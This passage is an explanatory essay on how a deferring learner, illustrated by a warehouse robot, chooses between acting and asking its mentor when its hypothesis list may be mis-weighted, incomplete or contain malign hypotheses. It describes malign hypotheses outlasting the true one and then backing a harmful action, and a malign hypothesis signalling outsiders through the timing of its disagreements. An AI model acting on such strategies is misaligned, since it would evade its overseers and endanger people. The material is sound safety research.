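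With an α of 0.005, the original D is in the plausible set. The first of the ten versions has a posterior of only 0.001, below the required threshold of about 0.00496 (0.005 times the running total of 0.991). All ten versions are therefore excluded, and the robot moves the parcel.

For a red, light parcel beside a person, the three rules respond to these changes as follows:

| Prior and list | Posterior-weighted, τ = 0.95 | Unanimity | Plausible set, α = 0.005 |
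|---|---|---|---|
| Original | move | defer | defer |
| Equal priors | defer | defer | defer |
| D split into ten versions | move | defer | move |
| D left off | move | move | move |

Splitting an approving hypothesis can have the opposite effect. Under the β-set rule with β = 0.95, the original set contains A, B and C, so the robot moves the parcel. Suppose the designers split A into a hundred versions with slightly different definitions of "red", each with a posterior of 0.006. D, at 0.01, now ranks above every version of A and enters the set, so the robot asks, even though the designers have only described A in more detail and are no more worried about people.

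The ten versions of D disagree about a person five metres away, so they can't be merged as harmlessly as hypotheses that agree in every situation. Adding together the probabilities of all the hypotheses that reject the present action would avoid the problem, but that total is the dissenting mass, so comparing it with a cutoff turns the rule back into a weighted vote.

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee still holds after the split, as long as α shrinks with the prior of the true theory. If one of the ten versions is true and the designers treat its posterior of 0.001 as its prior, a δ of 5% requires an α below 0.00005 instead of 0.0005. The designers therefore have to know how finely their list divides the true theory, even though they don't know which theory is true. Kosoy's margin rule is also sensitive to splitting, because it first discards every hypothesis whose own prior is too small.

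### Simplicity priors

Designers who do not want to choose every prior by hand can use a formula. The best-known one is the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives each computer program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer could calculate, so in principle it leaves out very little.

A learner that weighs all the hypotheses can also keep its errors manageable when the true hypothesis is long. In the debate on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen noted that the bound on its errors grows with the logarithm of one over the truth's prior, and so with the length of the program. For a truth of 1,000 bits, that logarithm is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, which by the earlier calculation allows at most 150 corrected errors at a 99% threshold. For a learner that always follows the single most probable hypothesis, the bound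 grows with one over the prior itself, which here is 2^1000.

The lengths depend on the programming language, however, and Christiano cited the choice of language as one reason to distrust such priors. Kosoy thought that any two reasonable languages would give similar results. Switching languages changes each program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator. A hundred extra bits add only 69 to the budget for total errors, but even a few bits can change a particular decision. If a new language makes D three bits shorter relative to the other hypotheses, D's weight rises eightfold and its posterior goes from 1% to about 7.5%. A robot with a 95% threshold then asks instead of moving the parcel.

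A more serious worry is Christiano's suggestion that a malign hypothesis could be shorter than the true one because it derives the truth by reasoning. Cohen tested this by arguing that if such a hypothesis can overtake the true one, then in a world where it was true, another should overtake it, and so on. Christiano replied that the first malign hypothesis gains by replacing a crude prior with a better one, and that there is no reason for the same gain to occur twice. He accepted that different malign hypotheses might lead at different times, such as one after a billion observations and another after a trillion.

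Christiano had considered something like Kosoy's proposed prior, in which a large, randomly wired machine locates the data within the world, and had found a loophole. The world's laws could describe a giant universe in which every possible program runs, and a location in that universe could then select any program with little loss of prior probability.

Kosoy answered that a randomly wired machine is unlikely to make that selection. To pick out a program of n bits, a machine with m internal states needs about n of them wired in a particular way, which has a probability of roughly m^(−n). For a 20-bit program and 1,000 states, this is 10^(−60), whereas the simplicity prior gives the program a probability of about one in a million. Her calculation deals with this loophole but does not rule out others.

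With neural networks, nobody writes down a prior. One commenter in the debate said that developers train a network and hope the training process favours the solution they want. The network still generalises in one way rather than another, so something acts as a prior, but the designers cannot read off the weight it gives to a hypothesis like D.

Another concern was that malign hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth could all match its predictions until it dropped out of the plausible set, and then all support the same harmful action. Cohen replied that this would fail if α was small enough. The proof that the true hypothesis probably stays in the set holds whatever the other hypotheses predict, but it requires the truth to be on the list.

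### When the truth is missing

Suppose the correct rule for the warehouse is "move light parcels unless a person is near", which is not on the robot's list. The mentor's answer "leave it" about a red, heavy parcel is then correct, but it eliminates both A and D, and D, though false, had kept the robot from injuring the person. The robot now has unanimous agreement and 100% of the posterior in favour of an action that will injure someone.

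If the robot later learns that it should have left the parcel, it eliminates B and C too, and the version space is empty. The unanimity rule, read literally, then permits every action, because there is no remaining hypothesis under which it would be wrong. Designers have to add an instruction to defer when the version space is empty. An empty version space does show that the true hypothesis was missing from the original list, though possibly only after an injury.

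Balsubramani repeats Li and colleagues' point that it does not make sense to demand that a learner make no errors if the truth may be missing from the list of hypotheses. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* works out how many errors a learner must accept in that case. It assumes that the truth differs from some hypothesis on the list in at most l situations, and that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision.

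Even a list with one hypothesis can then force endless questions. Let the hypothesis be "leave every parcel", and let the truth contain up to l exceptions. An adversary presents a new situation each time and chooses the right answer as follows:

1. If the learner answers "leave", the right answer is "move". This is an error, and it uses up one exception.
2. If the learner answers "move", the right answer is "leave". This is also an error, and it uses up no exceptions.
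3. If the learner defers, the right answer is "leave", again without using up an exception.

A learner allowed fewer than l errors will reach its limit while at least one exception remains. From then on, every new situation could be that exception, so the learner must always defer. Choosing answers at random does not avoid this.

If the learner may make k errors and k is at least l, it can limit the total of errors and deferrals to

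e × (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1 − l)),

where e is about 2.718. With 2^20 hypotheses and one possible exception, the limit is about 5.7 million if the learner may make one error, and 434 if it may make four. A few permitted errors thus make an imperfect list workable, but that is no help if the first error could be fatal.

### Certainty about a wrong hypothesis

An agent that weighs its hypotheses can become certain of a false one, because a posterior only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another. Suppose the robot should move red, heavy parcels unless they are fragile, and 60% of these parcels are not fragile. None of the robot's hypotheses includes fragility. As before, the robot assumes that 5% of the mentor's answers are mistakes, so each answer shifts the odds by a factor of 19.

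Fifty answers will on average contain thirty that say "move" and twenty that say "leave". This multiplies the odds by 19^10, bringing them to about ten trillion to one. The robot is then practically certain that all these parcels should move, although 40% of them should stay. In general, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypothesis gives the observed answers the highest probability on average, even if that hypothesis fits them badly. Here, each answer raises the log odds by an average of (0.6 − 0.4) × ln 19, or 0.59.

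A robot with a 99% threshold would stop asking as soon as one kind of answer was ahead by two, which takes about four questions on average. About 69% of the time it would conclude that all red, heavy parcels should move, and otherwise that they should all stay.

One precaution is to add a hypothesis that the mentor's answers about heavy parcels are random, each with probability one half. This hypothesis never approves an action. Even if its posterior started at one in a million, it would overtake the others after about 25 answers, and the robot would go back to asking. But this only works if the robot keeps collecting answers, for example through random checks.

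### The cost of learning without the truth

Several results show that learning is slower when the learner can't assume the truth is on its list. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the KWIK framework so that even the best available hypothesis could be slightly wrong. They found that an efficient learner of this kind still produces an efficient reinforcement learner, but that learning can be "substantially slower" than in the original framework, even on simple problems.

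The slowdown can occur even when the mentor makes no mistakes. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning Through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) shows that two hypotheses are enough to cause it. If one of the two is true and the mentor is reliable, the learner can identify the true one from a single answer about a case on which they disagree. If both are false, the number of answers needed can grow like 1/ε², where ε is the largest allowed gap between the learner's error rate and that of the better hypothesis.

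The fragile parcels show why. If 51% of heavy parcels are sturdy, "move them all" is slightly better than "leave them all". To the robot, the mentor's correct answers look like tosses of a slightly biased coin. Telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 7,000 tosses.

*Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (2021) finds a similar gap for learners that choose which cases to ask about. On some problems, a learner that must find the best hypothesis on its list, even if none is correct, needs exponentially more answers than one that can assume the list contains the truth. The gap remains exponential even if the list is only slightly wrong. But the assumption gives no advantage on the simple problem of finding a cutoff point on a line.

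Deferral can recover some of the lost speed. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy argue that a learner needs exponentially fewer answers if it may decline to classify a case and take a penalty instead. A robot that can defer on heavy parcels only has to find out that neither of two nearly equal hypotheses is good enough, which is usually much easier than finding out which one is better.

### Is a good enough hypothesis sufficient?

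Cohen thought that an imitator could avoid much of this difficulty. An agent that models the whole world has to model the computer it runs on, but an imitator has to model only its mentor, which can be smaller than the computer. Demski asked whether this ignored the computer's effects on the mentor, for example through its questions. Cohen conceded that his theory assumes the mentor's behaviour does not depend on how the computer operates, but he expected the computer's influence to be minor in practice.

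Demski's broader concern was that no realistic hypothesis predicts everything about a person. He imagined a mentor, Sally, with strong opinions about flowers, butter and many other things. A harmless hypothesis happens to be right about her views on flowers, and a malign one happens to be right about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in Sally's life, the harmless hypothesis predicts poorly for a while and drops out of the hundred most probable. The new top hundred may all be malign, and could then agree on something harmful.

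Cohen replied that the set needs only the best realistic harmless hypothesis, not a perfect one. For every malign hypothesis that is right about butter, there should be a harmless one that is equally right about butter. This argument is supported by the fact that equal predictions preserve the odds between hypotheses. If the harmless hypothesis starts with a tenth of the malign one's prior, its posterior stays at a tenth of the malign one's for as long as the two make the same predictions, so a low enough cutoff will include both.

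The argument assumes that the harmless twin is on the list. Cohen admitted that a practical search for hypotheses might find the malign version and miss the harmless one, and that he had no reliable way to avoid this.

Demski also pointed out that when the true hypothesis is not on the list, the leading hypotheses can keep changing places forever. This would happen in the warehouse if exactly half the heavy parcels were fragile. The lead of "move" over "leave" would then wander at random, and each side would eventually be ahead by any given number. If the robot kept asking, each side's posterior would at some point fall below any fixed cutoff.

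Cohen considered this less of a problem over a finite lifetime. The hypothesis that is best at the end cannot have fallen too far earlier, so some value of α would have kept it in the set throughout, but designers could only calculate that value afterwards. He also expected an intelligent system to generate new hypotheses, such as one that combines what the others got right about butter and flowers.

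If the search for hypotheses is thorough, Cohen's reply is a reasonable answer to the danger that only malign hypotheses survive. It does not protect the person beside the parcel, because B and C can agree on an action that injures someone even if neither hypothesis is malign.

### Sets of priors and incomplete hypotheses

If the designers cannot agree on the weights, they can give the robot a set of priors, as Bewley's decision maker has a set of probability distributions. Suppose the set contains both teams' priors, and the robot acts only if the vote share reaches 95% under each. The share for moving the parcel is 99% under one and 75% under the other, so the robot asks. Using a set reduces the influence of any single choice of weights. But if every prior in the set gives D a probability of zero, the robot still moves the parcel.

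*Infra-Bayesianism*, an approach that Kosoy has helped to develop, deals more directly with the case where the true hypothesis is missing from the list. It lets a hypothesis describe some parts of the world and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst case within the set. If the list includes a true but incomplete description of the world, that can be enough for a guarantee, though the guarantee covers only what follows from that description.

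For example, an incomplete hypothesis might predict that moving light parcels is safe when nobody is near, but make no prediction about heavy parcels or about what happens with people nearby. The mentor's mixed answers about heavy parcels therefore could not refute it. In the worst case it allows, moving a heavy parcel is harmful, so the robot would defer. The more a hypothesis leaves open, the more often the worst case makes the robot ask, which is also the drawback of a wide set of priors.

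In the debate with Christiano, Kosoy said that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis should model only the parts of reality that the available computing power can handle. She thought the approach resolved many of the philosophical problems with choosing a prior, though some details remained unresolved. An agent still needs a prior over incomplete hypotheses, and she expected that specifying the right one would take researchers most of the way to building artificial general intelligence.

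Christiano was fairly unsure whether the approach would work. Demski thought that it or *logical induction* (a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them) could do better than ordinary Bayesian updating when the true hypothesis is not on the list. He was still wary of consensus rules, mainly because a malign hypothesis could signal to the outside world through the timing of its disagreements. Cohen replied that each such hypothesis could trigger only one question before the answer eliminated it, and he doubted that such a short message could do much damage.

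An incomplete hypothesis would also make the robot ask about a parcel beside a person, because the hypothesis specifies no action for that case. But the robot must recognize that the hypothesis does not cover the case, which it cannot do if it fails to register the person.
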